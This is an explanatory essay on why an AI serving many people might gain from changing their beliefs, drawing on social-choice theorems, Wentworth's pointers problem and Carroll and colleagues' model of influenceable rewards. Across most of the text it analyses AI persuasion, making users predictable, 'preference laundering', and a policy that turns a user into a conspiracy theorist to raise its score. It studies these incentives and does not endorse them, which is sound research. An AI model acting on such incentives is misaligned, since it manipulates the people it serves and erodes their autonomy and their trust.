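# Incentives for an AI to change people's world models so that their values are easier to combine

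## How people's values depend on what they believe exists

An AI system that serves many people at once has to combine what they value into a single choice. Much of what people value, such as peace for an ancestor's spirit, a place in heaven, or a better rebirth, depends on what they believe exists. When these people disagree about what exists, the AI may score better by changing some of their beliefs than by working with the beliefs they already have.

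In an invented example, a town has an AI choose the route of a new road. Half the residents believe that their ancestors' spirits live in a grove on the direct route and would suffer if anyone cut it down. The other half don't believe in the spirits. Each resident rates the finished road from 0 to 1, and the AI picks the route with the highest average rating. Believers give the direct road 0 and a detour 0.9. Unbelievers give the direct road 1 and the detour 0.6, because it makes their trip longer every morning. The direct road averages 0.5 and the detour 0.75, so the AI chooses the detour. If the believers stopped believing in the spirits before construction began, everyone would rate the direct road 1 and its average would rise to 1, with nothing subtracted for the lost belief.

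A person's *world model* is their picture of what exists and how it works, which they use to predict and to choose. Its *ontology* is the kinds of things it contains, and the two halves of the town have different ontologies. The spirits are a *hidden variable*, something in a person's model that the person infers but never observes directly. Most hidden variables are ordinary, such as another person's happiness, which we infer from their face and behavior. The *objective* is the quantity that an AI's designers have it maximize, here the average rating. Averaging is an *aggregation rule*, a procedure that turns many people's values into one ranking or choice. A veto is another aggregation rule, and it would have treated the believers very differently.

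### Values over things that nobody observes

In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) argues that human values in general are functions of hidden variables, which people infer rather than observe directly. He models a person as an idealized reasoner who chooses the action *a* with the highest value of E[*u*(*X*) | *a*], where *X* is all the variables in the person's world model, *u* is how good each combination of them is, and E is an average over whatever the model leaves uncertain. Very little of *X* is raw sense data. People infer even trees and cars from the light reaching their eyes. The model can also cover far more than the person ever thinks about, because it fills in details only when a decision needs them, and this lets people care about the happiness of strangers they will never meet.

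People also care about the true values of these variables, not just their estimates. Someone who hopes that a person missing for ten years is living happily wants that to be true, even though they may never find out. An AI that relied on people's estimates would therefore misjudge what they want. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. He ranks a world where a genocide happens out of frame as high as a peaceful one, but ranks it low if mass graves appear in a news photograph. The AI may conclude that he objects only to genocides that are reported. Having people rank the AI's actions instead of pictures would not solve the problem, because they can't foresee most of the consequences. Some actions are also missing from their world models entirely, as genetic engineering would have been for a premodern thinker.

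Suppose a person wants ghosts to actually be happy, not just to believe that they are. If ghosts exist, an AI could in principle find out what pleases them. If they don't, no state of the world counts as a ghost being happy or unhappy, so the AI can neither satisfy the value nor definitely fail to. The word "tree", by contrast, picks out a pattern that even an alien with a completely different picture of the world would discover. In programming, a pointer is a value that gives the location of something else, and Wentworth's problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, the variables in a person's model point to. An AI that plans with the person's own model inherits its errors and predicts badly, but one that plans with a better model finds no ghosts in it, so the value has no input.

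A reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* objected that real people learn rather than keep one fixed model of the world, so their values must already make sense across many hypotheses about it. The reviewer sketched a formalism in which a person has a loose basic ontology, every detailed hypothesis comes with a mapping back onto it, and the person's values attach only to the basic ontology. This explains how someone can keep caring about people after learning that people consist of quantum fields. The formalism handles ghosts less well because the basic ontology never changes. If a person's basic ontology includes ghosts, the ghosts remain under every hypothesis, and the AI must still assign them some state.

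### Translation and persuasion

An AI can deal with a value about something that doesn't exist, such as the happiness of ghosts, in two ways. It can translate the value into one about something real. For example, it might interpret the happiness of ghosts as tended graves and regular rites, which it can help with. The believer may well reject this translation, because they wanted the ghosts to be happy and not just the graves to be tidy. The AI can also persuade the person to stop believing in ghosts. The person's world model then no longer includes the happiness of ghosts, and their remaining values are about things the AI can affect.

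Wentworth treats the human's model as a fixed part of the problem, remarking that AI designers do not get to pick it, and does not discuss persuasion. But a deployed AI that talks with people every day can alter their models a little at a time, whatever its designers intended, and an optimizer has incentives to do so. Translation is an unsolved conceptual problem that in some cases has no answer, and the AI could not measure whether it had found the right one. Persuasion needs only ordinary conversation, its results show up in ratings, and one success makes every later decision about the grove easier. A training process that keeps whatever scores well could favor conversations that happen to leave people less attached to the spirits, even without any hostility to religion or plan to convert anyone.

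The direct road would score just as well if the believers still believed in the spirits but came to think that the spirits had moved to another grove.

How the designers write the objective determines whether this gain gives the AI an incentive to change people, in the strict sense that every best policy involves changing them. An AI that scored the road by the residents' original beliefs would gain nothing from changing what they believe.

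### How many people hold such values

In *The religion problem in AI alignment* (2022), Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist and atheist, argues that alignment research has largely ignored religious values. He attributes this to who does the research. In a 2019 survey of effective altruists, whose philanthropic movement has close ties to alignment research, 86% described themselves as atheist, agnostic or non-religious. The field's usual examples of human values are staying alive, getting the right pizza and keeping a vase intact. These differ in kind from the values of a Buddhist who wants to escape the cycle of rebirth, or a Christian for whom heaven outweighs anything in this life.

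Miller also points out that AI systems learn what people want from signals such as choices and corrections, but receive no such signals from people who have died. He asks where researchers would get training data on the destination of souls. Wentworth, in a later review of his own essay, offers a milder case, in which people pay to have their names on a plaque aboard a spacecraft leaving the solar system. If someone removed the plaque at the last minute, they might never know, but there would still be a fact of the matter, which a camera in the hangar could record. A camera couldn't show whether a soul is in heaven, though there is plenty of evidence about people's belief in heaven. An AI that learns from ratings can detect whether a user feels assured, feels anxious, or has lost interest in the subject, and a user who has lost interest no longer brings it a problem that it cannot solve.

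Miller put the religious share of humanity at over 80%. *How the Global Religious Landscape Changed From 2010 to 2020* (Hackett, Stonawski and colleagues, 2025) drew on more than 2,700 censuses and surveys and found that 75.8% of the world's people identified with a religion in 2020, down from 76.7% in 2010. Christians made up 28.8% of the world, Muslims 25.6% and Hindus 14.9%, while 24.2% had no affiliation. Miller had also expected high birth rates in religious countries to hold the religious share steady or push it up, but it fell over that decade. Although unaffiliated people are older on average and have fewer children, enough people left their childhood religion, most of them Christians, to outweigh this. One decade is weak evidence about 2100, the horizon of some of Miller's projections, and by either estimate a large majority of people are religious.

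Religious affiliation is a rough guide to what people think exists. Pew Research Center's *Believing in Spirits and Life After Death Is Common Around the World* (2025) covers 35 countries. Belief in life after death, which the survey did not define, ranges from 38% of adults in Sweden to 85% in Indonesia. Among religiously unaffiliated adults, 42% in the United States and nearly two-thirds in Peru hold this belief. More than half of Christians in Kenya, Nigeria and Ghana believe in reincarnation, which is not a mainstream Christian teaching. In the median country, 38% of adults think that ancestors' spirits can help or harm them, compared with 79% in South Africa and 20% in Sweden.

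Beliefs also differ within countries. In Bangladesh, 47% of Hindus and 17% of Muslims believe in the power of ancestral spirits. In Japan, 52% of women and 34% of men do, so even an AI that serves a single household may have to combine the views of people who disagree about whether these spirits have power.

Readers of Miller's essay raised two objections that bear on how much follows from these numbers. A devout Christian wrote that the afterlife matters relatively little to her, and that what counts is living as God asks, which leaves an AI plenty to help with on earth. Another reader held that most alignment research studies what goes on inside AI systems or how to make them follow instructions, and would look the same if every researcher were devout. That may be fair as a description of the research. It does not help the AI in the town, which has to put the road somewhere. (Miller and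 the computer engineer Wei Dai also debated whether an AI should ever reason people out of such beliefs.)

### Alike, easier to satisfy, or easier to predict

Several things change at once when the believers in the town lose their belief. To separate these changes, the table gives the average rating of each road under different distributions of belief.

| What residents believe | Direct road | Detour | Best available |
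|---|---|---|---|
| Half believe that spirits live in the grove | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Nobody believes in spirits | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Everybody believes that spirits live in the grove | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Half believe in spirits but think they have left the grove | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Making people's models alike helps even when it makes their values harder to satisfy. If all the unbelievers convert, the best average rises from 0.75 to 0.90, although the converts become harder to please. Before converting, they valued their favorite road at 1, and now they value no road above 0.9. It also helps to make values easier to satisfy, even if people still disagree about what exists, as happens when the believers decide that the spirits have left. The invented numbers somewhat overstate the benefit, since people in a real town would still want different roads even if their beliefs were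 identical.

The AI also gains when people's beliefs are easier to predict. Suppose it must choose a road for one newcomer and cannot tell whether the newcomer believes in the spirits. If both possibilities are equally likely, the detour is the better choice, with an expected rating of 0.75. If the AI could tell, it would choose the right road each time and expect 0.95, the mean of 1 and 0.9. It could achieve this by asking newcomers what they believe, or by pushing them toward firm opinions that are easy to read.

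The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave an early warning close to that last possibility in *Human Compatible* (2019). He wrote that algorithms that select social media content to maximize clicks do best by changing users so that they become more predictable, and that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on. The passage describes this mechanism but gives no measurements of it, and an algorithm might get most of its clicks by showing people what they already like. The mechanism would also make users less alike, because users at opposite extremes are each easy to predict but have less in common than before.

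*Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of the same book, asks how anyone could know that a machine built to satisfy human preferences would not take control of those preferences to make its task easier. According to the summary, Russell answers later in the book that the machine should optimize the preferences themselves and not a proxy. This would guard against a machine that tampers with its own measurements, but it seems weaker against one that changes the preferences, because that machine really does satisfy the new ones. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, presents the matter as an open problem. Preferences change with experience, so it is unclear whether a machine should serve the person of 2022 or the person of 2035, and it might gradually mold that person's preferences until they are "easier to satisfy." He compares this to the way culture and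 propaganda shape what people want so that they comply with existing powers.

Russell's warning is about preferences, and Wentworth's argument extends it to beliefs. If the believers in the town stopped thinking that a road could hurt their ancestors, they could still care about their ancestors as much as before, but their ratings would change as surely as if they had stopped caring.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats preference change as natural and locates the danger in large or rapid shifts that come mainly from the system. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering," in which a system slowly moves users toward wants that are commercially or politically valuable to someone else. Learning each person's preferences separately does not prevent this, and a personal assistant would still do better with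 a user who was easy to please or predict. However, an AI gains from people being alike only when it must make one choice for several of them. In that case, theorems on groups with differing beliefs show that disagreement about facts can not only lower the score but also rule out any satisfactory way of combining the members' values.

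## What is gained when everyone shares the same beliefs

The AI in the town combined the residents' values by averaging their ratings. The best-known argument for procedures of this kind comes from the economist Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. He considered people who rank gambles by expected utility, which means multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. He assumed that the group ranks gambles in the same way and that it obeys the *Pareto principle*: if everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must prefer it too, and if everyone is indifferent, so is the group. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities,

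*u* = *a*₁*u*₁ + *a*₂*u*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*u*ₙ,

give or take a constant. The theorem doesn't fix the weights. Equal weights give the town's average.

Everyone in this model faces the same gambles and agrees on the probabilities, as people do with a fair die. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) calls this assumption restrictive, because much disagreement about policy comes from different expectations about what will happen, even among people who want the same things.

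Harsanyi set such disagreement aside because, according to Metschl's *Agents in Discord. On Preference Aggregation under Uncertainty*, he held that rational people with the same information would have the same beliefs. On this view, everyone has a *common prior*, the same starting probabilities over the ways the world might be. Robert Aumann later proved that if people with a common prior have common knowledge of their current probabilities, those probabilities must be equal. Metschl replies to Harsanyi that many decisions can't wait for the missing information, and that sometimes nobody has it. In the town, it isn't clear what information about the spirits the residents could exchange.

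### Why differing beliefs put one person in charge

Suppose the group combines its members' beliefs and, separately, their values. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) required the group to adopt any belief that all its members share, and never to choose an option when every member prefers another. They proved that only a dictatorial rule for beliefs, in which the group takes its probabilities from one member, meets these conditions.

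*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin, 1995) reached a similar result for a group whose members' preferences are fixed. If their beliefs and tastes differ enough, the group can respect unanimous strict preferences only under a dictator. If the group must also side with anyone who has a preference when everyone else is indifferent, no group ranking meets both conditions. In these theorems, a "dictator" is a person whose beliefs or tastes the group's ranking copies, even if that person holds no office and gives no orders.

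The case of two people shows why. Alice and Bob assign probabilities *p*ᴬ and *p*ᴮ to the possible states of the world and have utilities *u*ᴬ and *u*ᴮ. The group has a single probability *p* and a single utility *u*. Give some baseline outcome a utility of zero for everyone, and consider an option that produces outcome *x* in state *s* and the baseline in every other state. Alice values this option at *p*ᴬ(*s*)*u*ᴬ(*x*), and Bob and the group value it in the same way with their own numbers. The Pareto principle makes the group's valuation of every option a fixed weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's valuations, so

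*p*(*s*)*u*(*x*) = *a* *p*ᴬ(*s*)*u*ᴬ(*x*) + *b* *p*ᴮ(*s*)*u*ᴮ(*x*).

Adding this up over all the states, whose probabilities sum to 1, gives

*u*(*x*) = *a* *u*ᴬ(*x*) + *b* *u*ᴮ(*x*).

The second equation gives Alice's and Bob's utilities weights in the ratio *a* to *b* in every state. The first gives a ratio of *a* *p*ᴬ(*s*) to *b* *p*ᴮ(*s*) in state *s*, which varies from state to state. If *a* and *b* are equal, and Alice thinks rain is 90% likely while Bob thinks it is 10% likely, then Alice's wishes should count nine times as much as Bob's if it rains and a ninth as much if it stays dry, which no single utility function can achieve. The ratios agree in every state only if Alice and Bob have the same probabilities or one of the weights is zero. If Bob's weight is zero, the group has Alice's utilities and, by the first equation, her probabilities as well.

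The argument needs Alice and Bob to differ in both tastes and beliefs. Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* gives the exact condition for two people, which is that their probabilities differ and no rescaling turns one person's utilities into the other's. A group can therefore avoid the problem by sharing tastes just as well as by sharing beliefs. The residents of the invented town do share tastes, since any of them would want to protect the spirits if they believed in them and would want the short road if they didn't. An AI there could average their beliefs and keep their common utilities without any conflict, but real neighbors tend to differ in both beliefs and tastes.

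An AI that averages each person's own expected utility, as in the town, always respects unanimity and gives everyone a positive weight. But when beliefs and tastes both differ, no single set of probabilities and utilities could produce its ranking, so an AI that plans with one world model and one utility function can't adopt it. Such an AI has to side with one person or sometimes override everybody. This problem would go away if everyone had the same beliefs. That gain in consistency is separate from the higher ratings that the town's AI obtained when the residents' beliefs changed.

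### The duel

Overriding a preference that everyone shares is sometimes less bad than it sounds. Gilboa and colleagues imagine two men deciding whether to fight a duel, which either can refuse. Each man assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting, and −5 to losing and dying. Both choose to fight because each is at least 85% sure that he will win.

Each man values winning the duel at 1, losing it at −5, and not fighting at 0. A man with probability *p* of winning therefore prefers to fight if *p* − 5(1 − *p*) is above zero, which means *p* is above 5/6, or about 83%. If each man believes he has an 85% chance of winning, each expects 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10 from the duel, so both want to fight. But these chances add up to 170%, so at least one man is badly mistaken. If they shared any belief about who would win, their expected utilities would add up to 1 − 5 = −4, and at least one of them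 would refuse. An AI that served both men and added up their expected utilities, each calculated from that man's own beliefs, would arrange the duel, because it would score the duel at 0.20 and no duel at 0.

Gilboa and colleagues call this *spurious unanimity*, agreement on a choice that exists only because disagreements over facts and over values cancel out. They took the term from Philippe Mongin, whose essay *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997) describes a poor country with old traditions whose people all want a bridge to a rich, fast-growing neighbor. Some of them want the old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to flood the country with foreign goods and techniques. The others love the old way of life and expect the bridge to add a little convenience and change nothing else. Mongin concludes that an international organization shouldn't fund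 the bridge on the basis of this agreement. He argues that an observer needs reasons to rank the options, and the people's reasons conflict.

As a remedy, Gilboa and colleagues propose restricting the Pareto principle. The group must be indifferent between two options when all its members are, but only if both options are lotteries, meaning that everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. They prove that this restricted principle holds exactly when the group's probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities and its utilities are a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The two sets of weights can differ. The theorem permits a dictator or negative weights, but further conditions can exclude both.

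Averaging the two men's beliefs with equal weights gives each man a 50% chance of winning the duel. Averaging their utilities the same way gives either man's death a utility of −2, the average of 1 and −5. The group therefore ranks the duel below no duel, without either man having to change his mind. If an AI's designers accept the restricted principle, the impossibility theorems alone give the AI no reason to change anybody's beliefs.

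The two men may feel overruled. Metschl points out that people might insist on a unanimous choice even when they know they make it for incompatible reasons. He discusses a milder restriction, due to the philosopher Isaac Levi, under which a preference counts only if the person would keep it after adopting any other person's probabilities. Neither duelist's preference counts under this rule, because neither would fight if he adopted his opponent's view of the odds. Gilboa and colleagues argue only that the men's agreement gives society no reason to prefer the duel, not that society should stop it.

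Averaging beliefs also causes problems, sometimes even when people agree. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and very few white ones. Two people each draw a ball, privately look at it and put it back. Both then report that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd, so any average of their probabilities would also make an odd total likely. But each person would say this only after drawing a white ball and expecting the other to have drawn a black one. An observer who knows the setup can therefore infer that both drew white and the total is two. The two people would reach the same conclusion if they told each other what they drew. Coming to share a belief helps everyone here because each person has evidence that the other lacks.

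Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, finds that averaging also goes wrong when new information arrives. In his version of the duel there are three states: the first man is stronger, the second man is stronger, or the second man has a better weapon. The average of the two men's beliefs gives these states probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. Everyone then learns that there is no better weapon. A rational individual who started with these average beliefs would update to about 0.83 and 0.17, but averaging the men's own updated beliefs gives 0.72 and 0.28. With the utilities Dietrich uses, this difference determines whether the group favors the duel. He shows that the group can avoid the mismatch by raising each member's probabilities to a power that serves as that member's weight, multiplying the results together for each state, and rescaling them to add up to 1. An AI that keeps learning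 about the world would run into this mismatch constantly, and changing people's beliefs until they match would also remove it.

### How small a difference is enough

In the standard theory, the impossibility does not fade as people's beliefs come closer together. Mongin shows that any difference in probabilities, however small, leads to infinitely many cases of spurious unanimity, provided that people's tastes conflict somewhere.

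Suppose one resident thinks a landslide on the new road is 10% likely and another thinks it is 11% likely. Both agree that a random draw has a 44% chance of success. Let *E* be the event that the landslide happens or, failing that, the draw succeeds. The first resident gives *E* a probability of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.44, or 49.6%, which is just under half, and the second gives it 50.16%, just over half. Now suppose the first wants the town to build a clinic and the second wants a school. Both will prefer the plan "a school if *E* happens, otherwise a clinic" to the reverse plan, because each thinks it makes their preferred building more likely.

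The people in this example don't need to have such exact opinions, and economists have asked whether vaguer ones would help. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) summarizes an earlier result by Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon about people who consider a set of probability distributions plausible and express a preference only when every distribution in the set supports it. Such a group can obey the Pareto principle and give everyone weight as long as at least one distribution is plausible to all of them. If one resident puts the chance of a landslide between 5% and 15% and another between 10% and 20%, the group can use the range they share, 10% to 15%. But both the individuals and the group will often have no view about which of two options is better.

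Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that this escape narrows once people regard some distributions as more plausible than others. In his model, each person *i* attaches to every distribution *p* a number *c*ᵢ(*p*), which is zero for the distributions that they find most plausible and rises as plausibility falls. A person considers one option at least as good as another if, for every *p*, its expected utility plus *c*ᵢ(*p*) is at least the other's expected utility. An implausible distribution thus has to speak very strongly against an option before it blocks the preference. Nakamura assumes that for each person there are two outcomes about which only that person cares. He then proves that under the Pareto principle the group's utility is a weighted sum, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and that the group's number for each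 distribution satisfies

*c*(*p*) ≥ *a*ᵢ*c*ᵢ(*p*) for every member *i*.

The group must find some distribution most plausible, with *c*(*p*) = 0. For that distribution, *a*ᵢ*c*ᵢ(*p*) must also be zero, so every member either finds it most plausible or has a weight of zero. Unless a single distribution is most plausible to everyone, the group has to ignore someone by giving them a weight of zero. This is true even when members nearly agree. If one resident finds 10% most plausible and the other finds 11% most plausible, the number each assigns to the other's estimate may be tiny, but it is above zero and stays above zero when multiplied by a positive weight.

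Sharing the same beliefs may not be enough if those beliefs are imprecise. Kurata and Nakamura consider a companion to the Pareto principle: if nobody thinks that one option is at least as good as another, the group mustn't think so either. In their example, Ann and Bob both put the chance of a certain state at anywhere from 20% to 80%. A reform would give Ann 30 in that state and −70 otherwise, and Bob the reverse, while the status quo gives each of them 0. For each of them, the reform is better at some probability in the shared range, so neither thinks that the status quo is at least as good. Yet with equal weights the reform is worth −20 to the group in either state, so the group prefers the status quo and violates the principle. They prove that a group that obeys this principle can take account of everyone's tastes only if all its members share one exact probability distribution.

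These results concern whether a group can respect every unanimous preference exactly, and they don't measure how much it loses when it can't. In the landslide example, if each resident assigns a value of 1 to their favorite building and 0 to the other, their shared preference for the plan over its reverse is worth 0.008 to one and about 0.003 to the other. An AI that ignored this agreement would do almost no harm. The theorems also provide no incentive for an AI to make people's beliefs more similar without making them identical. If an AI persuaded the second resident to lower their estimate from 40% to 11%, the impossibility result would still apply, although the AI's ratings might have improved a great deal.

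### When disagreement raises the score

In the impossibility proof, Alice's weight rises in the states she thinks likely, which a single fixed utility function can't reproduce. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) allows the weights to change. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half a cake at 20, a whole cake at 30 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's color, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

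If the robot splits the cake evenly, each of them gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob. Both prefer this policy, which amounts to a bet on the color. A robot that looked at the cake and then maximized a fixed weighted sum of their utilities could never carry out the policy, because the color changes nobody's utility. Critch and Russell prove that the robot has to multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot has observed. Equal weights become 9 to 1 in Alice's favor when the cake turns out to be red. Three independent observations that each favored Alice 9 to 1 would make the ratio 729 to 1. When people share the same beliefs, their relative weights never change, and Harsanyi's theorem follows as a special case.

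An AI that adds up the value each person expects under their own beliefs can therefore get a higher total when those beliefs differ. The table gives the total for each policy under different beliefs about the cake.

| Beliefs about the cake | Even split | Bet on the color | Best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are 90% sure it is red | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Each is 60% sure of their own color | 40 | 36 | 40 |
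| Each is 90% sure of their own color | 40 | 54 | 54 |
| Each is certain of their own color | 40 | 60 | 60 |

Mild disagreement adds nothing, because the bet beats the split only when each person is more than two-thirds sure. Beyond that point the total rises with their confidence. An AI scored on this total would do better if Alice and Bob were certain of opposite things than if they agreed, so it would have an incentive to make their beliefs differ.

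The extra points disappear once someone sees the cake. One person then has 30 points and the other has none, whereas an even split would have given them 40 in total. An AI scored on what people actually receive would split the cake and gain nothing from their disagreement. Gilboa and colleagues would presumably call the agreement to bet spurious, since it has the same structure as the duel, with lower stakes. Critch and Russell count the agreement in the policy's favor, because each person would choose the policy knowing exactly what the other believes. Critch (2017) explains the motive in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work: nations or families who expect too little from a shared AI may each build their own, and nations could end up in an arms race.

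The town's AI also scored each resident by their own beliefs, yet it gained when the residents came to agree. The difference is that Alice and Bob can settle their bet by looking at the color of the cake, while no observation can settle whether spirits live in the grove. The AI therefore can't promise the believers their preferred road if the spirits turn out to be real and the unbelievers theirs if they don't. It has to choose one road, and the disagreement only makes it harder to find one that both groups rate highly.

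### People who disagree about what exists

Most of these theorems assume that everyone assigns probabilities to one shared list of states. People with different ontologies may not have such a list. The natural fix is to pool all the states anyone has in mind and let each person give probability zero to those they reject. In the town, the pooled list has two states, one with spirits in the grove and one without. Believers and unbelievers each give probability zero to the state the other group accepts.

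Averaging beliefs still works on this list, and puts the chance of spirits at 50%. Dietrich's method of multiplying probabilities fails because both states get zero. He assumes that there is at least one state to which everyone gives a positive probability, because one state is true and no rational person can have conclusive evidence against the truth. Firm believers and firm unbelievers don't meet that condition. They also share no plausible distribution, so in Nakamura's model the group has to ignore someone. Exchanging evidence won't help, because ordinary updating never raises a probability from zero.

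Replacing the zeros with very small numbers lets the method work, but the result then depends heavily on which small numbers are used. If believers are 99% sure the spirits exist and unbelievers put the chance at one in a hundred, multiplying with equal weights gives a group probability of 50%. If the unbelievers say one in a million instead, the group's probability falls to about 1%. Few people could say whether one in a hundred or one in a million better describes their disbelief.

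Pooling also requires knowing people's utilities in states they rule out. An AI that gives the spirits a 50% chance of being real has to know how much an unbeliever would mind the direct road if they were. The unbeliever's choices can't reveal this, because they don't depend on what happens in a state the unbeliever gives zero probability. If unbelievers would care about the spirits as much as believers do, the detour wins by 0.75 to 0.50. If they would still care only about their morning drive, with everything else unchanged, the direct road wins by 0.75 to 0.675. Mongin discusses asking people what they would prefer if their probabilities were different, but doubts that the question always makes sense to them.

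The theorems also assume that any outcome can occur in any state, but "the spirits suffer" cannot occur in a world without spirits. One could let utilities depend on the state, and Mongin shows that if this dependence is unrestricted, the paradox disappears, because a weighted sum of everyone's valuations is then an acceptable ranking. But then nobody can separate beliefs from values by looking at choices. A resident who avoids the grove might think the spirits are 90% likely to exist, or think they are 45% likely to exist and care about them twice as much. Mongin considers this too serious a drawback, and when he adds enough structure to determine the probabilities, versions of the dictatorship result return for parts of the list.

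Showing people the list could change what they believe. Dietrich notes that the states in a model are usually tied to the possibilities people have in mind, and that people who become aware of new possibilities also revise their old beliefs. A resident who has never thought about the spirits has assigned them no probability at all, not even zero. If the AI asks her for a probability, she may start to wonder about the grove.

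In Critch and Russell's model, each person has their own set of states instead of a shared list, and people need only agree on which actions the AI can take and what it can observe. Their proof pools the states but labels each with the person whose model it comes from, as if a coin flip at the start had decided whose world is real. The AI judges each action for Alice within Alice's model and for Bob within Bob's. It therefore never needs an unbeliever's preferences about spirits, but it still faces Wentworth's pointers problem.

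In this scheme, people never lose influence because of beliefs that make no difference to what the AI observes. If believers and unbelievers expect the same observations after the road is built, their weights don't change. As long as the weights stay equal, the AI ranks the roads exactly as it did at the start, and it would still score higher if the believers lost their belief. But if the believers were certain that the fields would wither, a good harvest would reduce their weight to zero, and no later evidence could raise it again.

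## When the gain becomes an incentive to change people

People who disagree about what exists are harder to serve together, and the impossibility theorems show that a single ranking sometimes can't respect them all. That difficulty alone doesn't give an AI an incentive to change their beliefs. Weather forecasters would get better scores in a desert, but they have no incentive to create one because nothing they do changes the climate. An AI has an incentive to change what people believe only if its actions can change their beliefs, its score depends on the changed beliefs, and the gain is larger than what the AI loses by changing them.

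Each of these conditions can fail while the other two hold. An AI that chose the town's road from old survey forms, without dealing with residents, would have little chance to change anyone's mind. An AI that talked with residents every day but whose score came from those old forms could change many minds and gain nothing by it. An AI whose work ended next week might have the ability to change minds and something to gain, but no time for the gain to make up for the effort of persuasion.

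The ability to change people's views is probably the easiest condition to meet, and researchers can measure it. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) scores each participant's movement toward or away from an AI's position on a scale from −100 to +100, and separates people who switch sides from those who only become more or less sure. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* that an AI's actions could also shift a society's views by changing the society's demographics.

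### A model in which people can change

The standard model of an agent that acts step by step is the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state *s*, the agent takes an action *a*, the world moves to a new state *s*′, and the agent receives a numerical reward. The rule that assigns rewards never changes. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over the *horizon*, the number of steps that count.

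Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it change. They add the person's *cognitive state*, written θ, which covers everything in the person that affects how they evaluate outcomes, including beliefs, preferences and emotions. Their model has five parts:

- a set of world states *s*
- a set of cognitive states θ
- a set of actions *a*
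- a transition rule *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), which gives the probability that an action leads to a new world state and a new cognitive state
- a reward *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′; θ) for each cognitive state, which is the score that a person in state θ gives to that step.

The same person can therefore give the same step different scores at different times. The model does not specify which score counts, so someone has to decide.

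Carroll and colleagues write mostly about preferences and are more hesitant about beliefs. They find it strange to call it a change of reward when a person judges an AI's behavior differently only because they have learned something about the world. They allow it because methods that learn from human feedback record people's evaluations but don't reliably identify the reasons for them. An alternative is to model beliefs separately and score every step as a person with correct beliefs would, but in the case of the spirits, somebody would first have to decide which beliefs are correct.

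To say that an AI influenced someone, one needs a comparison. Carroll and colleagues use the *no-action baseline*, the way the person's cognitive state would have developed had the AI done nothing. If π₀ is the policy of always doing nothing, a policy π influences the person when

P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π₀).

This compares whole histories, so preserving a belief that would otherwise have faded also counts as influence. An objective creates an *influence incentive* when every optimal policy for that objective influences the person. If at least one optimal policy leaves the person as they would otherwise have been, there is no incentive in this sense, although an AI might still happen to learn an optimal policy that does influence them.

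The definition also counts side effects. Suppose an AI gets points only for literacy, in a place where reading happens to weaken belief in spirits. If every best policy teaches people to read, the objective creates an influence incentive, even though the AI would score just as well if the belief survived. A narrower definition, by Tom Everitt and colleagues, roughly requires that the AI could score differently if it could set the person's cognitive states directly. The town's AI meets that definition, but the literacy AI doesn't. Carroll and colleagues prefer the broader definition because accidental influence can do as much harm as deliberate influence.

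The baseline is hard to establish. Studies of social media have compared recommendation algorithms with chronological feeds, random recommendations, and no platform, and these comparisons can give different results. *Constructive Alignment* also measures influence against a baseline policy, and holds that the right baseline depends on cultural and developmental context. When cognitive states can't be observed, it proposes comparing how people behave in a fixed situation. If people have consulted an AI since childhood, it is unclear what they would have believed without it.

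### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the model's main example, an AI decides at each step whether to show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob starts out disliking them. He scores being left alone at 10 and being shown one at −100. Showing him one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores the next one at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the AI stops, he goes back to his old self. Adding up the scores that Bob gives at the time gives these totals:

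| Horizon | Always leave Bob alone | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 4 steps | 40 | 200 |

With three or more steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. The original Bob never wants to see conspiracy material, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, but the later Bob always wants to see it. In the total, the later Bob's enthusiasm offsets the original Bob's objection.

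A defender of the total could reply that if Bob minded so much, he should have scored the first step lower than −100. But to protect himself this way, Bob would have to know how many steps were coming and how highly his later self would rate them. His later self could also respond by raising his own scores, and Carroll and colleagues see no point at which this contest would stop.

Adding up scores can even favor a change that the person opposes both before and after it happens. In another of their examples, a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 before being influenced, and at 25 and 20 afterward. Both selves prefer inaction, but the AI still gets the highest total by influencing the person at every step except the last, because the influenced self scores both options higher.

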